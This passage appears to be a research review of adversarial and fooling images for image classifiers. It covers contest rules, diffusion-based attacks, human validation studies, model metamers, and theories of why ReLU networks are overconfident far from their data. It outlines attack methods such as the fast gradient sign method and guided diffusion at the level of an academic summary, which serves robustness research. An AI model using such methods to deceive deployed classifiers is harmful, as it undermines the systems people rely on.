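Brown and colleagues at Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a public contest, with prizes, to test defences against any image at all. The task was to tell birds from bicycles. A defending model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and a single confident mistake would defeat it. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs.

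Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any unambiguous image. At least three paid reviewers had to agree that it definitely showed one of the two objects and definitely not the other. The object had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and toys and drawings didn't count. Defenders could appeal against the reviewers' verdict. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

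The warm-up used three fixed attacks, two that made small perturbations to existing images and one that rotated and shifted them. Brown and colleagues warned that passing the warm-up would prove little. They had completely stopped both perturbation attacks with a trivial defence that added random noise to the input and rounded the output to 0 or 1.

In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on every warm-up attack, measured at 80% coverage. According to an April 2020 status note preserved in Ecosyste.ms' software index entry, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the organisers were verifying the result and preparing the full contest. The full contest apparently never opened. The project's code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025.

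### Diffusion models

Recent work mostly replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture appears. Stable Diffusion works this way and follows a text prompt. An attacker can prompt it with the true class and adjust the picture at each step to raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong class.

In *VENOM*, Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) stop pushing the image towards misclassification as soon as it fools the classifier, and resume if later generation steps undo the effect. They generated 2,330 images, five for each of 466 ImageNet classes. Of these, 99.18% fooled the ResNet-50 used to make them, and 34.98% fooled a vision transformer.

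Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, argue that this kind of guidance often just hides an ordinary small perturbation in a generated picture. The same starting noise gives almost the same image with or without the guidance. They wanted errors more like those networks make on real photographs, such as failing to recognise a shark because it is lying on sand. Their method therefore mixes in a second prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one. It also averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture, which weakens the effect of fine pixel patterns. Each run produced 2,000 images, taking about 103 seconds for each. The table gives the share misclassified when the attacker used ResNet-50 to make the images and could aim for any wrong label.

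| Images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet | ViT-H, a large transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing images, unaltered | 5.3% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Existing images, small perturbations | 99.4% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Generated, ordinary guidance | 99.9% | 44.3% | 38.7% | 29.7% |
| Generated, NatADiff | 99.3% | 72.1% | 65.3% | 45.3% |

The small perturbations barely transfer, while most NatADiff images fool even an adversarially trained network that wasn't used to make them. But Collins and colleagues count an image as a success whenever the classifier's output differs from the intended class, without asking people what the picture shows. Huang and Tang (2025) also define success by the classifier's output alone for *ScoreAdv*, another diffusion method, and report success rates of 97.6% on ResNet-50 and 51.2% on average across nine other networks.

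A test by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues casts doubt on these rates. They generated images using Stable Diffusion with no attack, and ResNet-50 labelled only 72% of them as intended, even after ambiguous class names such as "drake" and "black widow" had been removed. With all the names included, it labelled only 40% as intended. The usual measure would therefore count at least 28% of unattacked images as successful attacks. The results of Collins and colleagues may have the same problem. When they used ordinary guidance to aim for randomly chosen wrong classes, between 26% and 40% of the images fooled each network not used to make them, whichever network they had used. We would expect rates to vary this little if many of the images were simply poor depictions of their class.

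### Did the generator draw the wrong thing?

If a generator draws the wrong class in 1 of every 100 images, and a classifier misreads 1 in 100 of the rest, about half of the apparent classifier errors are the generator's. Searching for images that the classifier misreads can increase that share, because turning a 3 into a genuine 8 lowers the classifier's confidence in "3" just as well as fooling it does.

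Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured this with 364 human assessors. The researchers made 100 starting pictures with each generator and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly. An evolutionary search then altered their latent vectors until the classifier's answer changed. Two assessors said which class, if any, each resulting image showed. The figures below come from the searches with larger initial steps.

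| Task | Generator | Misclassified images | Judged valid | Intended class kept | Share of misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 | 27% |
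| ImageNet, teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

On SVHN, the diffusion search changed the classifier's answer for all 95 starting pictures, but human checks confirmed only four of the results as classifier mistakes. The confirmed share was much higher for pizza, so a single correction factor can't fix the results of studies that skipped the human check.

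The GAN's 44% on MNIST is also about half of what Song and colleagues achieved with their GAN. Their loss penalises distance from the starting point and uses a second classifier to keep the class from changing. The search by Maryam and colleagues uses only the classifier under attack, and it doubles its step size whenever it stops making progress. With smaller initial steps, it found only eight misclassified MNIST images from 99 starting pictures, but five of the eight kept their class.

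Another way to preserve an image's class is to pull latent vectors towards their average, where a generator produces more typical pictures. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tried this with StyleGAN2, a later GAN, in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. Moving each vector 40% of the way to the average raised the number of MNIST images that people accepted from 11 to 20 out of 25, though the images became less varied. On CIFAR-10 the number rose from 13 to 17, which could easily be chance in such a small sample.

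Image generators can preserve labels very well when they start from an existing picture. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses a diffusion model to alter dataset images, and assessors found that 299 of 300 altered images still matched their original labels. But those 300 were a random sample of everything the system produced. A sample of only the misclassified images would contain a higher proportion that no longer match their labels.

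Researchers still rarely ask people to check these images. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature on unrestricted attacks and found that many papers don't assess image quality at all or rely on automated scores that predict human judgement poorly. In its own study, 346 people rated photographs altered by six attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. None of the attacks produced images that passed as unmodified. Passing as unmodified is a stricter test than the one Song and colleagues set, since a picture can look artificial and still plainly show a 3.

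### Errors close to real images

The images that pass a human check show that classifiers err close to the data manifold as well as on static far from it, though it is harder to say how close. Song and colleagues paired each generated digit with a real one and asked people to pick out the synthetic image. People chose correctly 76.8% and 78.2% of the time for the two certified networks, where guessing would give 50%. For perturbations large enough to fool the same networks about as often, they chose correctly 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. The generated digits therefore look more natural than heavily perturbed ones, but they still differ visibly from real handwriting.

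Two networks with ordinary training correctly labelled 95.1% and 92.7% of the confirmed digits that Song and colleagues had generated to fool the adversarially trained MNIST network. Most of the attacked network's errors are therefore due to the network itself rather than to unclear drawing. Adding slight noise to the generated digits lowered the two figures to 78.3% and 73.8%.

Classifiers were already known to make errors on the manifold, because they get some real photographs in ordinary test sets wrong. The searches show that a confirmed error can often be reached by starting from a picture the classifier gets right. In the study by Maryam and colleagues, the diffusion search reached one from 63 of the 73 pizza pictures that the classifier had first labelled correctly.

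## Do fooling images contain anything a person can see?

People can't tell what a fooling image is supposed to show, but some of these images make sense to anyone who knows the network's label. One that AlexNet labelled "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and one it labelled "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Researchers disagree about whether the network responds to these details. They may be real features of the class, and a few parts may be enough to produce the label without the whole object. Or they may be by-products of the search that produced the image, while the network responds to something people can't see.

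### Stitching and buttons

Nguyen and colleagues argue that fooling images contain real features of their target classes. Their search rewards any feature that distinguishes one class from the others, so an image for "baseball" needs the stitching but not the ball. On MNIST, images evolved for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half. Fifty further runs produced similar features. On ImageNet, one kind of pattern received high confidence for three types of lizard, and another for three types of small, fluffy dog.

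The lizard images look alike partly because MAP-Elites can reuse an altered copy of one class's image for another class. But the network classified all three with high confidence, so it must respond to similar patterns for each lizard. Separate runs produced different patterns for the same lizards, which suggests that the network responds to several patterns for each class.

Many of the evolved images repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence fell slightly in many images. Photographs rarely show many pairs of fox ears or long rows of buttons, so a network that had learned the overall structure of objects should lose confidence when parts repeat. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than how they fit together.

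Goodfellow and colleagues, who had fooled networks with plain noise, attributed such structure to the search method. Both claims can be true. A network may be confident without stitching or stripes, but the removal test shows that repeated parts add a little confidence.

Kumano and colleagues see traces of the class in earlier fooling images, such as a pattern like an armadillo's shell, but none in their own sparse images. They didn't test this on people.

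The researchers compared values in the second-to-last layer of VGG16 for 50 sparse images and 50 photographs of each CIFAR-10 class. When plotted in two dimensions, the sparse "plane" images lay close to the photographs of planes, and the same was true of the other classes. This suggests that a few dots on black can produce much the same response late in the network as a photograph of a plane, although a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the layer's many other dimensions.

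Some of the sparse images also transfer. Of the five-pixel images that reached 90% confidence on ResNet50, 45% also did so on VGG16, although only 9% transferred in the other direction. Kumano and colleagues suggest that the altered pixels form features that different networks learn and people can't recognise. However, the backgrounds may account for some of the transfer, because both networks already label a plain grey image "ship" with 81% confidence.

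### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out how a network had classified an image. They told online participants that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and asked them to guess the labels. Most of the eight experiments recruited 200 people each.

Four experiments used 48 of the CPPN images that had fooled AlexNet. In the first, participants chose between AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from the other 47 images. In the second, the alternative was AlexNet's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob that it had labelled "bagel". In the third, participants chose from all 48 labels. In the fourth, they had the same 48 options but were asked "What is this?", with no mention of a machine.

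Another experiment used eight evolved images that looked like static. Participants saw a label with five photographs of that class and picked the static image that best matched the label. In all these experiments, most people agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify images, even images made to fool them.

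Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this measure reveals little about how much people agree with the network. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one, so about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of images on which people chose the network's label.

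| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN image, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| CPPN image, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| CPPN image, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CPPN image, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Label, choice of eight static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

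When people chose from 48 labels, they agreed with the network about five times as often as they would have by guessing, but still disagreed on nine images in ten. None of the 335 participants in those two experiments agreed with it on even half the images.

Agreement also varied between images. The image labelled "chainlink fence" looked like one, and most people said so. The image for "computer keyboard" had repeating rectangles, which narrowed the choice. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance. Among the rest, the most popular answer was often different from the network's label. Dujmović and colleagues infer that people mostly made educated guesses from colour and simple shapes, which ruled out some labels without singling out the right one.

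### Harder choices

If people were guessing in this way, they should do worse when every label fits the visible cues. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the CPPN images and four labels for each. One image showed a fluorescent orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano". The other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve something similar. On average, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were chosen at random. The network had given its own label more than 99% confidence with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

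The experimenters chose competing labels by eye for the features they shared with the images, so they had already assumed that the images have visible features. The test shows that these features are too general to identify the object. An orange curve suits a table lamp about as well as a volcano, though nobody would confuse clear photographs of the two.

The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class. A new group then matched labels to the images. Their agreement with the network was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, even though the network was equally confident about both. A network's confidence that an image shows a penguin is therefore a poor guide to whether people will see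 anything penguin-like in it.

Other fooling images gave people almost no information about the network's label. When people chose from ten labels, their agreement with the network averaged 26% on images made to fool ImageNet networks. On images made to fool MNIST networks, agreement was close to the 10% expected from guessing, and on MNIST static it was no different from guessing. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static for AlexNet and ResNet-18 by following the gradient until confidence passed 99%. Participants performed at chance when picking which of three static images matched a label, and no single image had a success rate significantly above chance.

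Zhou and Firestone had obtained 29% agreement on evolved static, so how static is made seems to affect what people can find in it. They noticed a small "object", often near the centre, in each of their eight images. Evolving static had rarely produced images that AlexNet classified with very high confidence, and the long search may have added some visible structure to the few it did produce.

Zhou and Firestone suggest that shared visual features may help explain why adversarial images transfer between networks. If so, people should do better on images that fool many networks. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 evolved images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People again did well with random alternatives, but scored slightly below chance with competing ones. Any features the networks shared were evidently not enough for a person to identify the class.

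The two groups disagree more about what counts as recognition than about the data. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants would have named the objects without a list of labels. They compare the task to seeing a dog in a cloud, where a person notices the resemblance but doesn't think the cloud is a dog. A standard classifier has to pick a label and can't separate resembling an object from being one. But this doesn't explain why it labels an orange curve "volcano" rather than "table lamp" with near certainty.

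### Images on which two networks disagree

The results of these guessing experiments depend on which wrong labels the experimenters offer. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) avoided this problem by making images that two networks classify differently and asking people which classes they see. At least one of the networks must be wrong, and the experimenters don't need to know the right answer in advance.

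Each network had a separate yes-or-no output for every class, so it could detect several classes or none. To make network A see a 7 where network B sees a 3, the method starts from static and follows the gradient to raise the score

c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that network A assigns to the presence of a 7. The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only if each network detects its own digit and rejects the other's. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75.

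They compared nine MNIST models in this way. Thirty people viewed 720 of the resulting images and 100 ordinary test digits. For each image, they rated the probability that each digit was present on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and they could rate every digit at zero. When both models were ordinary networks, trained only to tell the digits apart, the images usually looked meaningless, and people agreed with neither network. This was true even when one of the two had also been trained on various non-digit images.

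The images changed when one of the models was generative, meaning it learns what the images of each class look like. The best of these models, called Analysis by Synthesis, has a separate network for each digit and picks the digit whose network best accounts for the image. When Golan and colleagues made images on which it disagreed with an ordinary network, the result was almost always a recognisable digit, and people saw the one the generative model had detected. This model also predicted people's ratings best over the whole set of images, but the ordinary networks predicted them better on the ordinary test digits alone.

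On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks again produced images in which people saw none of the ten classes. A hybrid trained both to classify images and to model their distribution predicted people's ratings best. Two adversarially trained networks came next, and on the controversial images alone they did about as well as the hybrid. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

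### Noise that a network treats like a photograph

A fooling image only has to produce high confidence in one class, which is a small part of what a network computes. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) set a stricter condition in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded all the values that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the new image produced nearly the same values there. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour.

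Each stage of these networks depends only on the output of earlier ones, so a match at one stage carries through to the final label. The metamer must therefore contain every feature of the photograph that the network still uses after that stage, in whatever form the network detects it. If people relied on the same features, they should be able to recognise the metamer too.

Participants sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. They could usually recognise metamers matched to a photograph at a network's early stages, which stay close to the original. Their performance fell for later stages, and was near chance by the last stages for all ten standard vision networks. Many late-stage metamers look like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so participants apparently lacked the rough cues that had helped people with CPPN images. Networks trained without labels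 and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results.

These results count against the idea that networks detect the same features as people and differ only in ignoring how those features fit together. A metamer of a dog photograph contains everything the late stages respond to in the photograph, yet people see no parts of a dog in it. But a metamer is one of many images that produce the same values, and a search that starts from noise will tend to find a noisy one. Adding a preference for smooth images to the search made the metamers of a standard AlexNet easier to recognise, though they were still much harder to recognise than photographs.

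Other networks also had trouble with these images, and their success at recognising a network's metamers was a good predictor of people's success. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores or treats as equivalent is peculiar to that network and not required by the task. A follow-up method, *MAME*, uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

### Recognisable images from robust networks

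Adversarial training greatly changes what the same kind of search produces. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, using perturbations of Euclidean norm up to 3. They then altered images, by a distance of up to 40, to raise the network's score for a chosen class. Many of the results look like real animals and objects. The network labelled only 45% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, so high accuracy doesn't explain why the images are recognisable.

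Santurkar and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained to give the same answer under every small perturbation can't rely on faint patterns, so a large change in its score should require a change that people can see. *MAGIC* (2022) describes two competing accounts of what happens inside the network. One is that adversarial training makes the network learn more high-level features. The other is that it keeps the network's gradients close to the manifold of natural images, so following them leads towards realistic pictures.

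Santurkar and colleagues drew each starting point for the search from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, so it already had typical colours in typical places. Goodfellow and colleagues' objection to the evolved images, that the method supplies some of the structure, therefore applies here too. But Feather and colleagues started their search from noise, and adversarial training still made the metamers significantly easier for people to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. The searches by Salvatore and colleagues, which also started from noise, provide similar evidence.

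Santurkar and colleagues measured quality with automated scores instead of human judges. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259 on the Inception Score, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is higher for images that a classifier labels confidently, and the researchers acknowledge that images made to raise one classifier's score are likely to do well on it. Their pictures did worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that a robust classifier can also help an existing generator, because a diffusion model made better pictures when guided by a robust classifier than by an ordinary one.

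A classifier can rely on a feature that people can see but that isn't part of the object. Santurkar and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from zebras under perturbations limited in the max norm, then used it to turn pictures of zebras into pictures of horses. The changes did not produce convincing horses, and the network appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky.

Greater robustness does not reliably make a network's images easier to recognise. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the final-stage metamers. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted perturbations about equally well. The first filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the second began with a fixed imitation of the brain's first visual area. People recognised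 the first network's metamers much more often.

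## Why are networks confident about images far from their training data?

A classifier must assign a label even to an image of static, but it could do so with low confidence. An explanation of fooling images therefore has to account for the network's high confidence in parts of pixel space that contained no training images.

### Discriminative and generative models

Nguyen and colleagues base their leading hypothesis on the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model, such as a standard classifier, learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. A generative model learns p(y, x), the joint probability of the label and the image. Summing p(y, x) over all labels gives p(x), the probability of the image itself.

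A discriminative model estimates how probable each label is given an image, but not how probable the image itself is. Suppose there are only two classes, and a certain image of static has a joint probability of 9 × 10^−20 with "cat" and 1 × 10^−20 with "dog". The probability of "cat" given the image is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, as high as for a fairly clear photograph of a cat. A generative model could discount this label because p(x), the probability of the image, is only 10^−19.

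Training puts boundaries between the training images of different classes, and these boundaries continue through the rest of pixel space. The region on the "cat" side can be far larger than the part that photographs of cats occupy. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an image in such a region, far from any boundary, can get high confidence even if it is nothing like the photographs. They couldn't test whether generative models avoid the problem, because those available at the time did not work well on images as large as ImageNet's.

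Later evidence on generative models is mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one called MP-DBM, which misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits but 97.5% of digits with each pixel shifted by 0.25. This test used perturbed digits rather than static, and the model didn't use p(x) to reject anything. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites reports that generative models can give high probability to images unlike their training data. The best generative model in experiments by Golan and colleagues was more successful, but those experiments used only digits.

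The hypothesis also assumes that confidence rises with distance from the boundary, but learning p(y|x) does not require this. A discriminative model could be confident near its training images and give every class equal probability elsewhere. Whether it does so depends on the functions it is built from.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues blame functions that are too close to linear. Their argument starts with a linear classifier for two classes, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. The sum, w · x, is the first class's lead over the second. Adding a perturbation η changes it to

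w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the lead increases most when ε is added wherever the weight is positive and subtracted wherever it is negative. Each change adds ε times the size of the weight, so with n pixel values and weights of average size m, the lead grows by ε × m × n. The same ε therefore has a larger effect on images with more pixels.

If ε is 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, and m is 0.01, the lead grows by 0.03 for an MNIST image with 784 values, which raises a confidence of 0.5 to 0.508. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the lead grows by 5.9, which raises the same confidence to 0.997. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, random changes typically move the ImageNet lead by about ε × m × √n, or 0.015.

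Goodfellow and colleagues point out that deep networks are nonlinear but designed to behave almost linearly, because this makes them easier to train. If a network is close enough to linear, one gradient calculation should find a damaging perturbation. Their fast gradient sign method calculates how the network's training error depends on each pixel value, then shifts every value by ε in the direction that increases the error.

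With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. Softmax regression misclassified 99.9% of the digits. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the method made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of test images. Goodfellow and colleagues take the success of such a crude method as evidence for their explanation.

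They also use it to explain why different networks make the same mistakes. If each network resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data, the networks should also agree on wrong labels. When the maxout network and softmax regression both misclassified a digit altered to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

For images far from the data, the argument holds even when n is small. Doubling every pixel value doubles w · x, so a linear classifier keeps becoming more confident as an input moves away from the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that models built from linear parts behave reasonably only on a thin manifold around the training data.

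### Linear classifiers that small changes don't fool

Tanay and Griffin object that the argument about dimensions leaves out the size of the original score, w · x, which also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows. In the worked example, both an ordinary photograph's lead and the effect of the perturbation would therefore be about 192 times as large at ImageNet size as at MNIST size.

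They tested this by training linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the digits, the perturbations needed a Euclidean norm of 4.6 on the small images and about 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was 0.16 in both cases, so the perturbations were just as visible on the large images, even though these had over 50 times as many pixels.

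Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity alone is not enough to produce them. The images were 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, a linear classifier gave weights near zero to the left half and roughly equal weights to the right half. To change its answer for an image from the black class, you have to brighten the right half past middle grey, and a person would then also say that the image had moved towards the white class.

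Their alternative explanation is boundary tilting. Suppose the classes differ in one direction of pixel space and the images hardly vary in another. A boundary that tilts steeply along the second direction can still separate the images, but they lie much closer to it. If the images don't vary at all in the second direction, tilting the boundary by 81 degrees reduces every image's distance from it to 16% of what it was, without changing any labels. If the variance there is a millionth of that in the first direction, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels.

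A classifier can acquire such a lean by overfitting, or fitting accidents of its training data. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their artificial problem with pure noise. With a suitable penalty on large weights, training still produced a classifier that only visible changes could fool. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted all the training images perfectly, including the noise, and barely visible changes could fool it. Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks are vulnerable for a similar reason, but they didn't test this. They write that nobody yet knew how to prevent it in deep networks.

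Their artificial classifier is still easy to fool with images unlike its training data. It ignores the left half of the image, so an image with a plain black left half and a white right half scores about the same as a real member of the white class, although no image in that class looks like this. A right half that is 90% white and 10% black gets a score four fifths of the way from neutral to fully white, even if the black pixels form a drawing. A linear score depends only on how far the input extends along the weights, so being strange in every other respect doesn't change it.

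### Counting the linear pieces

Researchers can measure whether deep networks are nearly linear around photographs. Most networks in this literature use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is affine, meaning that each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A straight line between two images therefore splits into segments, and the network is affine on each one.

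*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, an algorithm that finds all these stretches. Within a stretch, the weighted sum entering each unit changes at a constant rate, so the point where it crosses zero can be found by division. If the sum goes from −1 at one end to 2 at the other, the unit switches on one third of the way along. ExactLine cuts the line at every such point for the first layer, then does the same for the next layer within each resulting stretch. The algorithm often takes only seconds on networks with over 60,000 units.

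Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the stretches over which a network is linear on lines from test images to versions altered by the fast gradient sign method. The lines crossed many stretches, whereas they would have stayed in one if the network were linear around each image. They also crossed more than lines in random directions did, with a median ratio of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10 for networks with ordinary training. For one picture of a bird that was altered into a "cat", there were 213 stretches per unit of distance in the adversarial direction and 129 in a random one.

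Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each later stretch, because many stretches with nearly the same slope would still form an almost straight line. They found an average difference of more than 250% and concluded that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false.

They also found that one form of robust training, called DiffAI, produced networks with about a third as many stretches as ordinary networks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Standard adversarial training reduced the number of stretches on CIFAR-10 but increased it somewhat on MNIST.

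These measurements rule out the strict version of the linear explanation, in which a photograph and its adversarial copy lie on the same affine piece. A weaker version requires only that the wrong class keeps gaining as the image moves in the chosen direction. Comparing whole gradients doesn't measure this directly, because the gradient's thousands of components could change a great deal while the slope along one line kept its sign. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's scores along one such line, the wrong labels were stable over a wide range.

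The number of pieces near a photograph matters little for fooling images, because the maker of a fooling image can change every pixel across its full range. How the scores behave over long distances matters more.

### Networks that lose confidence far away

Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way to linear classifiers, producing almost no response to an input far from every point they store. Each unit stores one point in pixel space, and its response is typically e^(−γr²), where r is the input's distance from that point and γ sets how fast the response fades. With γ = 1, the response is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.0001 at a distance of 3.

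Hein and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Consider an RBF network with K classes and a softmax output. For any two classes, add up the differences between the weights they give to each unit, ignoring signs, and let s be the largest such total. Every class's confidence is within δ of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest stored point satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln( s / ln(1 + Kδ) )

With ten classes, γ = 1, s = 100 and δ = 0.01, the required distance is 2.64. Beyond it, every class has a confidence between 0.09 and 0.11.

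The RBF network that made no confident errors on the noise of Goodfellow and colleagues still made many mistakes on perturbed digits. It misclassified 55.4% of them at ε = 0.25. But its average confidence in these wrong labels was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. (A figure as low as 1.2% is possible because the outputs of such a network need not sum to 1.)

RBF networks generalise poorly, however. Shifting a digit slightly can move it a long way in pixel space, so a unit that stores the original may not respond to the shifted copy. A linear unit responds to every input in a certain direction, which covers far more variation but also produces false alarms. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both in deep RBF networks, but every version that resisted perturbations had a high error rate even on its training data. They suspect that the models that are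 easiest to train are generally also easy to fool.

### A theorem about ReLU networks

Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks lack the RBF guarantee. Take almost any image x and multiply all its pixel values by a factor α. As α grows, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1. For any target below 1, such as 0.9999, there is thus a factor that reaches it. The proof has four steps:

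1. Fix which hidden units are on and which are off. Every layer then multiplies its input by fixed numbers and adds fixed constants, so the network's scores have the form Vx + a, where V is a table of weights with one row for each class and a is a list of constants.
2. The inputs that produce a given on-off pattern satisfy one linear inequality for each hidden unit. They therefore form a polytope, a region with flat sides that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of polytopes is finite.
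3. Increasing α moves the input outwards along a ray from the origin, which is the black image. Once the ray has left a polytope it can't return, because the polytope would then have to contain the stretch in between. Since there are finitely many polytopes, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
4. In that last polytope, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. The class with the largest v_k · x gains on all the others at a constant rate. Its lead grows without limit, so its softmax confidence tends to 1.

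Suppose there are two classes, the ray has entered its last polytope by α = 1, and the scores there are 0.8α − 1 and 0.3α + 1.

| Factor α | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Confidence in class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 15 | 7 | 0.9997 |

Class 2 has the higher score at first because of its constant, but the constants become negligible as α grows, and class 1 overtakes it because its score rises faster.

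The theorem requires the rows of V to be distinct in every polytope. If two classes had the same row, neither class's score would outgrow the other's. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network, except where the output is constant. Even with distinct rows, two classes can tie for the fastest growth along particular rays, but these rays make up a negligible share of all directions, so the theorem still holds for almost every direction.

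Adjusting the output of a trained network doesn't remove the problem. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant to make the network less confident. If the constant is 10, the top score's lead grows a tenth as fast, but it still grows without limit. Rejecting images with low confidence scores doesn't help either, because the network is highly confident about these images.

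*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the problem mainly to using a single setting of the weights. Averaging the predictions over many plausible settings lowers confidence on a distant input because some of the settings disagree about it. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that, in a simple two-class version, the averaged confidence tends to a constant below 1 as the input moves farther from the data, but not necessarily to one half. Other remedies change the network itself, such as the extra class in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) and the joint classifier in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021). Both come with proofs.

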